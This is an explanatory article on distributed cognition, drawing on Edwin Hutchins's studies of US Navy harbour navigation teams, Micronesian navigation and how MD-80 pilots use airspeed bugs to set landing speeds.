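# Distributed cognition in navigation crews, cockpits and control rooms

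## The crew and its instruments as one unit of study

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats thinking as a process spread across people, tools and representations such as charts, dial readings and spoken numbers. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, developed it from the mid-1980s, first aboard US Navy ships and later in airliner cockpits. He studied the crew together with its equipment, whereas a psychologist would ordinarily study one navigator or one pilot. In *Distributed Cognition* (1994), Rogers and Ellis list air traffic control, hospital wards, engineering offices and teams of programmers among the settings that other researchers had already studied in this way.

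The approach suits jobs that crews do routinely but that need more information than one person can gather and process in the time available. One example is navigating a large naval ship. On the open sea a single sailor usually does it alone, but a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, because the computations may then exceed what any individual can manage, according to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes standing on the bridge of a Navy ship coming in to Seattle in November 1980 and logging every engine and helm command from the first slowing of the engines until the crew shut them down. He counted 61 in 75 minutes, about one every 74 seconds, and the navigation team had to keep track of the ship's position throughout. Some sailors sight landmarks from the open wings of the bridge, and another draws the position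 on the chart using numbers that others have read out or written down.

### The same questions, asked of a larger system

Cognitive scientists of the time usually explained what a person does by asking how the mind represents information and how it transforms, combines and passes on those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, a 1995 paper on airline pilots, Hutchins holds that this classical approach works "with little modification" for a unit of analysis larger than one person. The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and in that paper it is the whole cockpit, including the two pilots and their instruments, paperwork and conversation.

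Studying the crew and its instruments as one unit lets a researcher directly observe much of what passes between the parts of the system. An observer in a cockpit can read the dials and cards and hear the pilots speak, whereas a psychologist studying an individual mind has to build careful experiments and infer its contents from behaviour. Hutchins therefore claims that a researcher can explain much of the cockpit's behaviour from the representations inside it, without describing the processes inside the pilots. However, the pilots' own memories are also part of the system and remain hidden. Hutchins concedes that without further evidence he cannot tell how long those memories last or how good they are.

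Memory is a psychological term that can also describe a crew and its instruments together. Hutchins speaks of a cockpit's memory when the crew creates some content inside the system, saves it, and later uses it to organise what it does. The definition doesn't specify where the content is stored, so it can cover a number in a pilot's head or a line in a ship's log that one sailor writes and another reads a minute later.

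Treating a crew and its instruments as one unit can involve a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim, about method, is that researchers can learn something by describing the crew and its equipment in the vocabulary of cognitive science. The stronger claim is that such systems have cognitive properties of their own that cannot be reduced to those of the individual members. A reader can accept the method and remain undecided about the stronger claim, which some philosophers reject.

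The idea of an organisation as a thinking system is older than Hutchins's work. James March and Herbert Simon described firms in similar terms in *Organizations* (1958), and in 1964 the anthropologist John Roberts asked what information a whole society holds, where it is held and how it can move. Hutchins regards his own work as new in its attention to what representations are physically made of and what people physically do to move information from one to another.

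### Basic terms

His vocabulary is small, and a single number on a ship's bridge can illustrate most of it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Anything that stands for something else | The number 135 in a ship's log, which stands for the direction in degrees from the ship to a lighthouse |
| Representational state | The particular content that a representation holds at a given moment | The latest log entry is 135 now and 141 three minutes later |
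| Medium | The material that holds a representation | Paper keeps the number for years; a voice on a telephone line carries it for a second |
| Artifact | A made object that takes part in a cognitive task | The telescopic sight through which a sailor reads the number |
| Functional system | The people and things that come together to perform one task | The sailors, sight, telephone, log and chart that a team uses to find the ship's position |

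The last term comes from the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. In his book, Hutchins describes computation in a crew as a process "realized through the creation, transformation, and propagation of representational states" (quoted in Halverson 2002, *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*). A direction becomes a reading in a sight, then a spoken number, then a written number, and finally a pencil line on the chart, which is a result that nobody had at the start. This description does not commit Hutchins to a particular view of what kind of computing goes on inside each person.

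Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, an encyclopaedia entry, works through a smaller case that shows why the functional system matters. A ship covers 1,500 yards in 3 minutes; how fast is it going in knots, that is, in nautical miles per hour? Most people would reach for paper and algebra. An experienced navigator sees at once that the answer is 15, by a rule of thumb: take the yards that the ship has covered in 3 minutes, drop the last two digits, and what remains is the speed in knots. The rule works because an hour contains twenty 3-minute intervals and a nautical mile is close to 2,000 yards, so 100 yards per interval comes to about one nautical mile per hour. (The exact figure for 1,500 yards is 14.8 knots, near enough for the purpose.)

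If the ship instead covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes, the 3-minute rule no longer fits, and the navigator uses a nomogram, a printed sheet with three logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the sheet so that it touches 4,000 on the distance scale and 7 on the time scale, then reads the speed, about 17 knots, where the edge crosses the third scale. The navigator has lined up a ruler and read a scale, while the person, ruler and sheet together have solved a division problem. Hutchins insists on distinguishing the skills a person needs to use an artifact from the computation done by using it, and he blames many difficulties in cognitive science on confusing the two. Someone who sees only the quick, correct answer could easily make this mistake and credit the navigator with fast arithmetic.

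### Two principles and three kinds of distribution

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000), which Hutchins wrote with two San Diego colleagues, is the fullest general statement of the approach. It offers the approach as a foundation for research on how people use computers, and presents distributed cognition as a perspective on all of cognition rather than a special kind that happens only in groups. Two principles set it apart from other approaches.

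Traditional research on cognition takes the individual as its unit of analysis. Hollan and colleagues think this unit is sometimes the right size, but at other times too large or too small. They propose that researchers find the elements that work together in a process, wherever those are, and draw the boundary around them. On this view, an event is not cognitive just because it happens in a brain, and events that involve several brains can be cognitive too.

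The other principle is that if the unit of study can include paper and speech, thinking can also include events outside one person's head, such as moving an object or reading a number aloud to a colleague. Hollan and colleagues add that physical surroundings not only give people extra storage but also let them replace one set of mental operations with another, as when the navigator with the nomogram lines up an edge instead of doing algebra.

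Researchers who watch people at work with these principles in mind find cognition spread in three ways:

- Across the members of a group. One sailor sights a landmark and another plots the result.
- Between people and objects. The navigator's eye and hand do part of the speed problem, and the printed scales do the rest.
- Over time, so that the products of earlier work change the nature of later work. Surveyors measured the coastline long before the ship arrived, and the navigator who uses their chart never has to.

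Hollan and colleagues describe social organisation as a form of cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed structure through which information flows, because the way a group is organised largely determines who learns what, and when. They also say that coordination takes effort to maintain. Dividing a task therefore adds work, and Hutchins warns in his book that two people do not always do better than one.

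Hutchins sets the boundary of the unit with a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who advised drawing it so that nothing inside is left inexplicable. In practice this usually means drawing it where little information crosses. The boundary can change from one hour to the next on the same ship. Halverson, a former member of Hutchins's laboratory, gives the example that in open water the unit navigating the ship is one sailor on watch with several tools, while in the harbour approach it is a team with specialised equipment working much faster.

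The rule leaves room for judgement, which is a weakness because two careful analysts could bound the same bridge differently and reach different accounts of how it works. Halverson compares distributed cognition with activity theory, an approach from Soviet psychology that centres on an individual's activity in its social setting, and finds that activity theory has much better names for its parts. Distributed cognition names few of its constructs, which makes it harder for newcomers to apply. Halverson also defends distributed cognition against the complaint that describing people and artifacts in one language denies people their humanity. Hutchins writes that the people in his larger unit cannot be described entirely in computational terms, and he spends part of the book on military rank because rank affects who talks to whom.

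### How Hutchins gathered his evidence

In *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins outlines the career that led him to study ships. He begins with his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea in 1975 and 1976, where he studied how people reason in public litigation. He then built a model of traditional Micronesian navigation, mostly from published accounts, and went to work for the US Navy on computer-based training for steam propulsion and radar navigation.

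Hutchins's 1980 visit to the bridge was almost accidental. He had spent most of a week below decks with the boiler technicians, one of whom told him that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck for an arrival or a departure. Hutchins went up for the last few hours because he wanted daylight and fresh air, with the engine commands as his professional excuse, and found that the navigation team interested him more. He began the study itself in the summer of 1984, when his Navy laboratory in San Diego let him choose his own subject. The choice was easy because he had navigated racing yachts. He still expected to study the thinking of individuals, and says he saw the importance of how thinking was distributed socially only after his first study period at sea.

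Seifert and Hutchins took notes on every ship they observed, made extensive audio recordings of teams at work aboard two ships, and recorded both sound and video aboard another. All the conversations in *Cognition in the Wild* are transcribed from audio recordings, with invented names for the ship and the people. Hutchins explains in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* that years later he digitised his video and went through it again, this time to see how navigators use their bodies when something disturbs the work.

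From 1989 he mainly studied commercial aviation, in a project he began with the psychologist Donald Norman. By the time of the 1995 paper, Hutchins had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, on old and new aircraft, domestic and ocean routes, and US and foreign carriers. He held a commercial pilot's certificate and had completed the full conversion course for the Boeing 747-400. He also studied manuals, interviewed pilots and analysed recordings of crews in flight simulators. Hollan and colleagues call this mix of methods cognitive ethnography. They consider technical expertise indispensable to it, because an observer who does not know what the equipment is for cannot tell which actions matter.

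Such fieldwork is good at finding practices that nobody would have thought to test. Pilots, for instance, routinely put the test pattern up on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is in progress. Designers did not intend this use, and a psychologist reading the manuals would have no reason to look for it. Hollan and colleagues doubt that any method except observation could have discovered it.

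Observation is much weaker at establishing causes. Experienced navigators often say they feel a bearing as a direction relative to their own body, so that when they face northeast, a bearing of 135 degrees feels off to the right. Some of the errors Hutchins watched them catch seemed to involve this sense. But Hollan and colleagues admit that observation alone cannot establish what role it plays, and they propose an experiment with expert navigators to find out. The same limit applies to any claim that a particular tool or habit makes a crew safer, because an observer on a working ship cannot take the tool away and see what happens.

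An observer also cannot say much about rare failures. Hutchins never saw a crew on his flights fail to work out and set its approach speeds, the speeds that keep an aircraft safely above a stall as it slows to land. But he says that crews do sometimes miss such items, and that the results sometimes make headlines. If crews forgot on one flight in 1,000, someone who watched 100 flights would have about a 90% chance of seeing no lapse. Crews may also take more care with a researcher sitting behind them.

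Hutchins calls the published cockpit study a "somewhat stylized account" of standard procedure, because he saw no way to present real flights to readers who are not pilots without overwhelming them with technical detail. The study describes how the system works when crews follow the procedure, and it includes no counts of how often they depart from it.

### Three workplaces

Hutchins studied the ship's bridge first and in most depth. The team there finds the ship's position by sighting landmarks and plotting their directions on a chart, and repeats this every few minutes while the ship is near land. Most of the work happens on paper and over telephone lines, which makes it unusually easy for an observer to follow.

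An airliner's cockpit has a smaller crew and a faster pace. The pilot flying controls the aircraft. The other pilot, whom airlines now call the pilot monitoring and Hutchins calls the "pilot not flying", talks to air traffic control, operates the systems and reads the checklists. The two pilots share many displays, including an airspeed dial on each side with movable markers on its rim, and follow strict rules about who does and says what.

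In a control room, several people use screens, telephones and radio to monitor and direct things they mostly cannot see, such as trains or aircraft. Rogers and Ellis review studies of the London Underground, American airports and air traffic control centres, and report the common finding that staff coordinate their work and cope with unexpected events partly by overhearing one another and dividing the labour flexibly. Sociologists and anthropologists did most of this research, and many of them entirely dismissed the study of computation in group work. Their observations are a partly independent check on Hutchins because they had no stake in showing that a group computes.

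## How a navigation team computes a ship's position

A ship near land needs to know its position far more often than a ship on the open sea. *Introduction To Marine Navigation*, a chapter of the US government's manual for mariners (usually called Bowditch), divides a voyage into ocean, coastal, harbour and inland waterway phases, each with its own requirements for accuracy and for how often the crew must find the ship's position. Keller and Bazerman (1996) report in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, that the harbour team on the helicopter transport he calls the *Palau* had up to ten members and usually worked out the position every three minutes. Navigators call a position found in this way a fix, so Hutchins calls each round of this work a fix cycle.

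A navigation team computes the ship's position from bearings, which are directions from the ship to landmarks ashore, measured in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 135 (southeast), the ship must lie somewhere on the line running northwest from the lighthouse. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a course guide to the book, describes this line of position as a one-dimensional constraint, since the ship could be anywhere along it. A line from a second landmark crosses the first at a single point, which gives the ship's position, and crews add a third line as a check.

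### One round of the fix cycle

Suppose a ship is heading north with the coast to the east. The chart shows a lighthouse, a water tank and a church tower on a north-south line 6,000 yards east of the ship's track. The tank is 6,000 yards north of the lighthouse, and the tower is 6,000 yards north of the tank. At the first sighting the ship is level with the tank. The numbers are invented, but the procedure is the one used on the *Palau*.

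The team chooses its landmarks before the sighting. Each must appear on the chart and be visible from the ship, and their directions should differ widely. An error of one degree in a bearing shifts its line on the chart by about 105 yards at a distance of 6,000 yards. That moves the fix by about the same amount if two lines cross at a right angle, but by about 600 yards if they cross at 10 degrees. The bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, know each landmark by a name or short description and have to match it with an object on the shore.

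A bearing taker looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark and a scale of degrees together, with a hairline for reading the scale. The scale follows the ship's gyrocompass, so it gives bearings from true north whichever way the ship is heading. The sailor turns the sight until the hairline covers the lighthouse and reads the number, 135, when a colleague gives the signal over the intercom. At 15 knots the ship covers more than 8 yards a second, so a reading taken ten seconds late is taken 84 yards further on. Two bearing takers share three landmarks, so one takes two sightings in quick succession.

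The bearing taker then reports the digits over a shared telephone circuit. Only one person can speak at a time, so readings for the same moment arrive one after another. The recorder writes each one in the bearing log and repeats it aloud for the plotter, who stands alongside.

The plotter has to turn 135 back into a direction, and uses a hoey, a protractor with an arm. *Hoey Position Plotter*, a notice in the *International Hydrographic Review*, describes a half-disc of celluloid with a grid of squares, a scale of 180 degrees and a jointed arm that a brake holds in place. The scale is marked for both halves of the compass, so a plotter can set the arm to any bearing without calculating an angle. The plotter sets the arm to 135, lines up the grid with the north-south lines on the chart, slides the tool until the edge of the arm touches the printed lighthouse, and draws a line. The plotter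 doesn't have to reverse the bearing to get the direction from the lighthouse to the ship, because both directions lie along the same line.

The tank bears 090 and the tower 045, and all three lines cross 6,000 yards west of the tank. Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the water's depth. The team occasionally compares the visual fix with radar and other readings.

Three minutes later the bearing takers report 141, 104 and 053, and the lines cross about 1,500 yards further north. Because the bearings are reported in whole degrees, this time the lines enclose a triangle about 110 yards long instead of meeting at a point, even though nobody has made a mistake.

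The plotter can now project the ship's next position by dead reckoning. If the ship keeps its course and speed, it will be another 1,500 yards north after three more minutes, and the lighthouse should then bear 146, the tank 117 and the tower 063. The projection shows which landmarks will be useful and helps the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement. Seifert and Hutchins note that a naval vessel under way always has a plot of its past and projected movements.

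| Step | Medium | What carries over | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the landmark | Chart symbol, then a name | Which object to look for | Its position on the chart |
| Sighting | Image in the alidade, against a scale | Direction to the nearest degree | What the landmark looks like and how far away it seems |
| Report | Speech on the telephone circuit | Landmark and three digits | The view, including any haze |
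| Bearing log | Writing on paper | Landmark, digits and time | Any hesitation in the voice |
| Hoey | Angle of a celluloid arm | Direction | Landmark and time |
| Line of position | Pencil line on the chart | Direction, now tied to the landmark's position | The digits |
| Fix | Crossing of the lines | The ship's position at one moment | How good each sighting was |
| Projected position | Mark further along the track | Latest position, course and speed | Any turn or change of speed still to come |

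### Why no member needs the whole computation

The lighthouse's direction starts as an angle in the world, is passed along as a three-digit number, and becomes an angle again on the hoey. The crew uses digits because sailors can speak and write them quickly, and a line cannot be sent by telephone. But nobody can find the ship's position by looking at two numbers in a log, so the plotter draws the bearings as lines and finds the position where they cross.

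A bearing gives only a direction, and nobody in this example measures the distance to the lighthouse. The plotter gets the distance from the chart, by drawing lines through the printed positions of two landmarks. Algebra would give the same result. Suppose the lighthouse is 6,000 yards east of a starting point, the tower is 6,000 yards east and 12,000 yards north of that point, and the ship is *x* yards east and *y* yards north of it. A bearing of 135 to the lighthouse means that *x* + *y* = 6,000, and a bearing of 045 to the tower means that *y* − *x* = 6,000. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 6,000, which is the position level with the tank. The plotter solves both equations at once by drawing two lines and seeing where they cross.

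In a passage quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins says that each transformation is easy for the person who performs it, and that in the proper order "these trivial transformations constitute the computation of the ship's position". A bearing taker has to find the landmark, read the number at the right moment and report it without talking over anyone. Seifert and Hutchins found that the bearing may be only a string of digits to this sailor, whereas the plotter has to interpret it as a direction. In principle, a sailor who could not read a chart could take good bearings for a plotter who could not see the coast.

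The people and tools at work also change within a single round of bearings. While a bearing taker lines up the sight, the active functional system includes that sailor, the hairline and the scale. A few seconds later, it includes the sailor's voice, the telephone and the recorder. Hutchins therefore describes a sequence of tasks as a sequence of functional systems.

The steps have to happen in the right order. Keller and Bazerman attribute the regularity of the work to naval regulations, standard training and the practices of the particular ship. Senior members understand the whole process and supervise it, but even the navigator works mainly from charts and logs, and nobody is aware of everything happening at a given moment. According to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which summarises the case study for designers of cooperative systems, the order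 of steps is fairly standard, but who carries them out can change with the watch, the weather and the ship's distance from land.

One person can also do all of it. According to *Piloting*, another chapter of Bowditch, a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings alone, and has to leave out whatever is not essential to safety. A navigator who remembers each bearing while walking from the sight to the chart needs no telephone or recorder. The Navy's larger team can take bearings simultaneously and keep a written record of every fix.

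Hutchins's description has some independent support. A mariner on the gCaptain forum wrote that Hutchins's 1990 chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, clearly explains how the job was done on US Navy bridges from 1972 through 1987. The mariner added that another team, in the ship's combat information centre, plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly dropped. Hutchins covers that centre in the book but not in the chapter.

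Navigation also suits this kind of analysis unusually well. In his review of the book, the sociologist of science Bruno Latour calls it one of the best "fruit flies" of cognitive science, because the work has a strong hierarchy, formal procedures and a calculation that the crew must finish whatever happens. Many kinds of teamwork have none of these. Blomberg cites two researchers on human-computer interaction, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who think the approach suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, since a group without one is hard to describe as solving a problem.

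### The three-minute rule at the chart table

The team can find the ship's speed from the same chart with the three-minute rule: the distance in yards covered in three minutes, with its last two digits dropped, is the speed in knots. A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so a ship that covers *d* yards in *t* minutes is making (*d* ÷ 2,025) × (60 ÷ *t*) knots. When *t* is 3, this comes to *d* ÷ 101.3. Dividing by 100 instead overstates the speed by about 1.3%, which is close enough for the purpose. Intervals of two and four minutes are much less convenient because their divisors are about 68 and 135. Hutchins (2007), in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, remarks that virtually all ship navigators know the rule and few know why it works.

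At the chart table the navigator does not even need to measure the distance as a separate step:

1. The navigator puts one point of a pair of dividers on the previous fix and opens them until the other point reaches the new one.
2. Without changing the gap, the navigator moves the dividers to the printed yard scale and puts one point on zero.
3. The other point lands on the mark with the label 1,500, and the navigator reads it as 15.

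To find the ship's speed, the plotter spans two pencilled fixes with dividers and reads the distance between them off a printed scale. The elapsed time is already known, because the fixes are three minutes apart.

Hutchins argues that the dividers and the scale change the navigator's task rather than amplify the navigator's arithmetic. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, an online summary of the 1990 chapter, reports that he compared several ways of finding a ship's speed, including a calculator, algebra on paper, a nautical slide rule and the three-minute rule. He concluded that the specialised tools turn the task into one "where the answer or the path to the solution is apparent". As with the nomogram, the navigator does no division and only has to hold the dividers at a fixed gap and read a label on the scale.

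Hutchins later criticized his 1995 analysis because he had written little about the navigator's eyes and nothing about the hands. The dividers have to open easily during the first step and keep their gap during the second, and an adjustable friction lock makes both possible. The navigator has to see the same printed scale, labelled in yards, as a scale of speed. Hutchins also suggests that an unusual tension in the hand can alert a navigator to an unusual distance. At a steady 15 knots, the dividers open to the same width every three minutes, so a wider gap would mean that the speed has changed or somebody has made an error. His suggestion is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show how often navigators notice errors by touch.

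### Work that others did earlier

Much of the computation was finished before the ship reached the harbour. Surveyors had measured the positions of the landmarks, and chart makers had chosen the projection, the method of drawing a curved surface on a flat sheet. On a Mercator chart every true bearing is an angle to the north-south lines, and the hoey relies on this. A plotter can use the same straight edge anywhere on the sheet without knowing the mathematics of the projection.

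Hutchins calls this precomputation, a term that covers both partial results and the means of computation. The printed position of the lighthouse is a partial result. The yard scale is a means, since it makes a whole class of problems easy but contains no fact about this voyage. He regards the gradual build-up of such tools over generations as a cognitive process. In *Material anchors for conceptual blends* he adds that reasoning needs stable representations of its constraints, and that people can make an idea stable by tying it to a physical object. The printed scale keeps the relation between length and speed fixed, so the navigator can concentrate on the dividers.

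The team can also do some of this work on the day. *The American Practical Navigator*, known as Bowditch, instructs teams making a transit to tape their charts in a stack in the order of use, so that changing charts takes little time. The team also has to align its plotting arm with a north-south line each time it changes charts. These jobs move work from the busiest minutes to quieter ones.

### Marr's three levels and Micronesian navigation

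Hutchins uses a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, to compare different kinds of navigation. Marr distinguished what a system computes, how it represents the information, and the physical means that carry out the computation.

| Level | US Navy harbour team | Micronesian navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem the system solves, and under which constraints | Find the ship's position from directions, distances, speed and time | Find the canoe's position from directions, distances, speed and time |
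| Representational: the form of the information and the steps that use it | Degrees and nautical miles, and a ship that moves across a fixed chart | Directions of stars, and islands that move past a still canoe |
| Implementational: the physical means | Alidade, telephone, log, hoey, chart and up to ten people | The navigator's senses, memory and imagination |

Hutchins claims that one description at the computational level covers every known technical form of human navigation. He describes the constraints that any navigator can combine. Besides lines of position, navigators can use circles of position, since a known distance from a landmark puts the ship somewhere on a circle around it. They can also match depth readings with the contours on a chart and use the relation between distance, speed and time.

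Micronesian navigators sail hundreds of miles of open ocean without instruments and reliably reach very small islands. The navigator mentally tracks the direction of an island off to one side, beyond the horizon, against the points where known stars rise and set. Hutchins, in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, reports that once out of sight of land, the navigators imagine that the canoe is stationary while the islands ahead come closer, those at the side slide past, and those behind fall further back.

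The same change appears in the harbour approach example, where the water tank bore 090, then 104, and should next bear 117. A US Navy plotter treats the change as the ship's movement along the chart, whereas a Micronesian navigator would think of the tank as sliding backwards past the ship. The Navy team measures the bearings and uses the constraint to work out how far the ship has gone. The Micronesian navigator cannot see the distant island, so he uses the constraint in reverse, judging how far the canoe has gone and working out where the island must now lie.

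Hutchins and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued in a 1984 paper that imagining the islands moving makes the problem simpler. The stars are so far away that their rising and setting points barely shift during a typical voyage. The navigator can therefore picture the canoe and the star points as still and move only the islands. A navigator who imagined the canoe moving past fixed islands would have to move the whole ring of star points along with it.

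European and American researchers repeatedly read their own assumptions into this system and, according to UCSD's course guide, reached false conclusions about it. Marr's levels help explain why. Someone who treats a moving ship on a fixed map as part of the problem itself will think moving islands are a mistake, when they are only another way to represent the same problem. The evidence has a significant gap, because Hutchins never sailed with the navigators and some of his published sources come from German ethnographers who worked in the western Pacific around 1900. He believes the account is adequate but says he cannot be sure.

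The levels also apply within a single team. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3* includes a study question on the sense in which the implementational level of the whole system is the computational level for an individual on watch. A sailor who reads a scale when signaled is part of the team's physical means of finding the ship's position, but reading the scale is also a problem the sailor has to solve, with its own representations and methods.

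### Satellites and electronic charts

Satellite positioning uses the same kind of constraint as a circle of position. A receiver works out its distance from several satellites whose positions are known, and each distance puts the ship somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. The receiver finds where the spheres intersect and displays the latitude and longitude. An electronic chart continuously updates the ship's position on a map of the surrounding water.

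By 2002, Bowditch described ships on which equipment did much of the old work. *Navigation Processes*, a chapter of that year's edition, lists the parts of a modern ship's navigational suite. They include an electronic chart system that replaces paper charts and has the radar picture laid over it, and an autopilot linked to the same system. The 2017 edition of *Navigation Processes* describes a similar bridge, now with closed-circuit television and automated control of machinery and cargo. It says that crews are shrinking as the technology arrives, which gives each remaining member more responsibility, and that the navigator is becoming a manager of electronic and human resources.

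These changes remove most of the steps in the table of the fix cycle. Nobody has to find the lighthouse, speak its bearing, write it down or set an arm to it, so a ship can do without the bearing takers, the recorder and much of the plotter's job. The remaining people set up the equipment, compare sources and decide what to do when the sources disagree. The older methods stayed in use for a while. *The American Practical Navigator* includes both calibrating the plotting arm and testing the satellite receiver in its preparations for a transit, and a 2004 photograph from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, shows an alidade, used for taking bearings, on the bridge wing of its ship *Thomas Jefferson*.

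Many people still contribute to each position, but more of them are now ashore. They operate the satellites, survey the seabed and prepare the chart files. On the *Palau*, team members spoke each intermediate result aloud, wrote it in the log or marked it in pencil, so others on the team could hear or see it. A satellite receiver does the equivalent steps internally, so a navigator who doubts the position on the screen has to check it against something else, such as a radar range, a depth reading or a bearing on a lighthouse.

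## How airspeed markers replace remembering with looking

The plotter on a ship's bridge finds the ship's position by looking at where pencil lines cross. Airline pilots use a similar method when they slow down to land. They have to change the shape of the wing at certain speeds. Instead of recalling those speeds, they watch a needle approach markers they set earlier in the flight. Hutchins analysed this task in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, using an airline's procedures for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 jet.

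### Why the right speeds depend on weight

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. Below a certain speed the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift and the aircraft abruptly loses height, even with the engines at full power. To fly slowly, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back edge, which enlarge the wing and increase its lift. Each setting of the slats and flaps has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which is a reasonable margin above the stall speed.

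Extending the flaps early could give pilots a wider margin, but fast air puts heavy loads on flaps. A manual that Hutchins quotes tells crews to wait until the aircraft is near the minimum speed, so they must change the wing within a fairly narrow range of speeds.

Those speeds differ from flight to flight because a heavier aircraft needs more lift. In steady flight lift has to balance weight, and for a wing of a given shape at a given angle to the air, lift grows with the square of the speed. The minimum speed therefore grows with the square root of the weight:

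*V*₂ = *V*₁ × √(*W*₂ ÷ *W*₁)

An MD-80 that weighs 122,000 lb should land at 128 knots with its flaps at 40 degrees. At 102,000 lb, its calculated landing speed is about 117 knots. A difference of 2,000 lb changes the landing speed by only about one knot.

An aircraft that comes in to land too slowly is close to a stall, responds poorly to its controls and may lack the energy to climb away if the crew abandons the landing. One that comes in too fast needs more runway and must brake harder. At 138 knots it carries about 16% more kinetic energy than at 128. Pilots call the speed that balances these risks the reference speed, or Vref.

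### From the weight gauge to the flap handle

In Hutchins's example, the fuel panel shows that the aircraft weighs 121,600 lb. The MD-80 computes this figure continuously, so the crew only has to read it. The pilot monitoring then turns to the 122,000 lb page in a booklet of speed cards. Each page lists the speeds for one weight, usually in steps of 2,000 lb, so a pilot who finds the right weight has also found the right speeds.

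| Flaps and slats | Speed on the 122,000 lb card | Speed bug on the dial | What the crew needs below this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in | 227 knots | Yes | Slats out |
| Slats out, no flaps | 177 | Yes | Flaps at 11 or 15 degrees |
| Flaps 11 | 155 | No | |
| Flaps 15 | 152 | Yes | Flaps at 28 or 40 degrees |
| Flaps 28 | 142 | No | |
| Flaps 40 | 137 | No | |
| Landing with flaps 28 | 132 | No | |
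| Landing with flaps 40 | 128 | Yes | Nothing safe: the aircraft is too slow |

The pilot monitoring puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying repeats them, so the pilot monitoring can hear whether the numbers are right. Each pilot then slides four black speed bugs along the rim of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. A fifth marker inside the instrument, which pilots call the salmon bug because of its orange colour, shows the automatic systems' target speed.

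Setting a speed bug still takes some memory. A pilot has to remember a speed, find it on a scale where some marks have no printed value, and move the bug there. Some pilots may read and set one speed at a time, and others may try to remember several. Hutchins thinks the most common error is probably swapping digits, such as 125 for 152. To make the card easy to read, its designers used larger type for the speeds that crews use most and put a box around the landing speeds.

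Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and the needle on the dial moves towards the bug at 227. The pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", which means slats out with no flaps. The pilot monitoring checks that the speed is suitable and moves the flap handle to the matching label, and the slats come out. The crew repeats this as the needle nears 177 and then 152. By now the crew has converted a weight on the fuel panel into, in turn, a page in a booklet, spoken numbers, positions on a dial, the name of a flap setting and the position of a handle.

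### Checking the bugs

Airlines build several checks into this sequence. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats have come out before slowing below the first bug, and the pilots may notice then if the two dials disagree. On the final approach, the pilot monitoring reads out the checklist item "Flight instruments and bugs". Each pilot compares their own bugs with those on the other dial and with the speed card, then answers aloud that the bugs are set and cross-checked.

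Comparing the dials is a good way to find swapped digits, because the two pilots would rarely swap the same ones. It cannot catch a wrong card, because both dials would then show the same wrong speeds. A crew that used the 102,000 lb card in a 122,000 lb aircraft would aim to land about 11 knots too slowly. To notice this, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel. The card usually sits a few inches below the panel, so this takes only a glance, but the checklist item on the bugs does not include it.

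The way the pilots divide the work adds another check, because two people consider whether the speed is right for the flaps. The pilot flying calls for a flap setting and the pilot monitoring moves the handle. This lets the pilot flying keep both hands on the controls while the flaps tilt the aircraft's nose, which Hutchins thinks was probably the original reason for the procedure.

### Six places to keep a speed

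The crew's information about speeds is spread over several media, which differ in how long they last, who can read them and what can disturb them.

| Medium | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What can disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fuel panel | It changes as the engines burn fuel | Both pilots | Nothing the crew does to the speeds |
| Speed card | The life of the aircraft; the open page lasts for the approach | Both pilots, once someone has put it up | Someone may mislay the booklet or open it at the wrong page |
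| Spoken speeds | Only while the pilot is speaking | Anyone who is listening | Radio calls and other talk |
| Speed bugs | The approach, until a pilot moves them | Each pilot on one dial, and on the other with a longer look | Little except a hand |
| Flap handle | Until someone moves it | Both pilots | Little except a hand |
| A pilot's memory | Unknown | That pilot | Interruptions, and other tasks that involve numbers or words |

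Speech lasts the shortest time of these media, but the pilot flying can hear a number without looking away from something else. This is an advantage over the other media because pilots on an approach often have too much to look at and little to listen to. Other cockpits use different media for the same job. When Hutchins was writing, crews of many older aircraft looked up the speeds in a table and wrote them on a plastic card with a grease pencil, or on any piece of flight paperwork. Crews with a flight management computer could call them up on a screen.

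Because the bugs stay where the pilots put them, the crew can prepare the speeds long before it needs them. Crews usually do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, between leaving cruising altitude and reaching 18,000 feet, when they have relatively little else to do. Later they must slow to 250 knots before descending through 10,000 feet, start extending the slats at about 7,000 feet above the airport, follow instructions from air traffic control, complete the checklist and select the final flap setting at about 1,000 feet.

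Hutchins writes that the bugs allow crews to compute the speeds arbitrarily far ahead of the landing. In practice, crews have to wait until the aircraft is fairly close to its destination, because the speeds depend on its landing weight, which they cannot predict well any earlier. They compute the speeds once they know the weight well enough and before they become too busy. Harbour navigators do something similar when they stack their charts in order before entering port.

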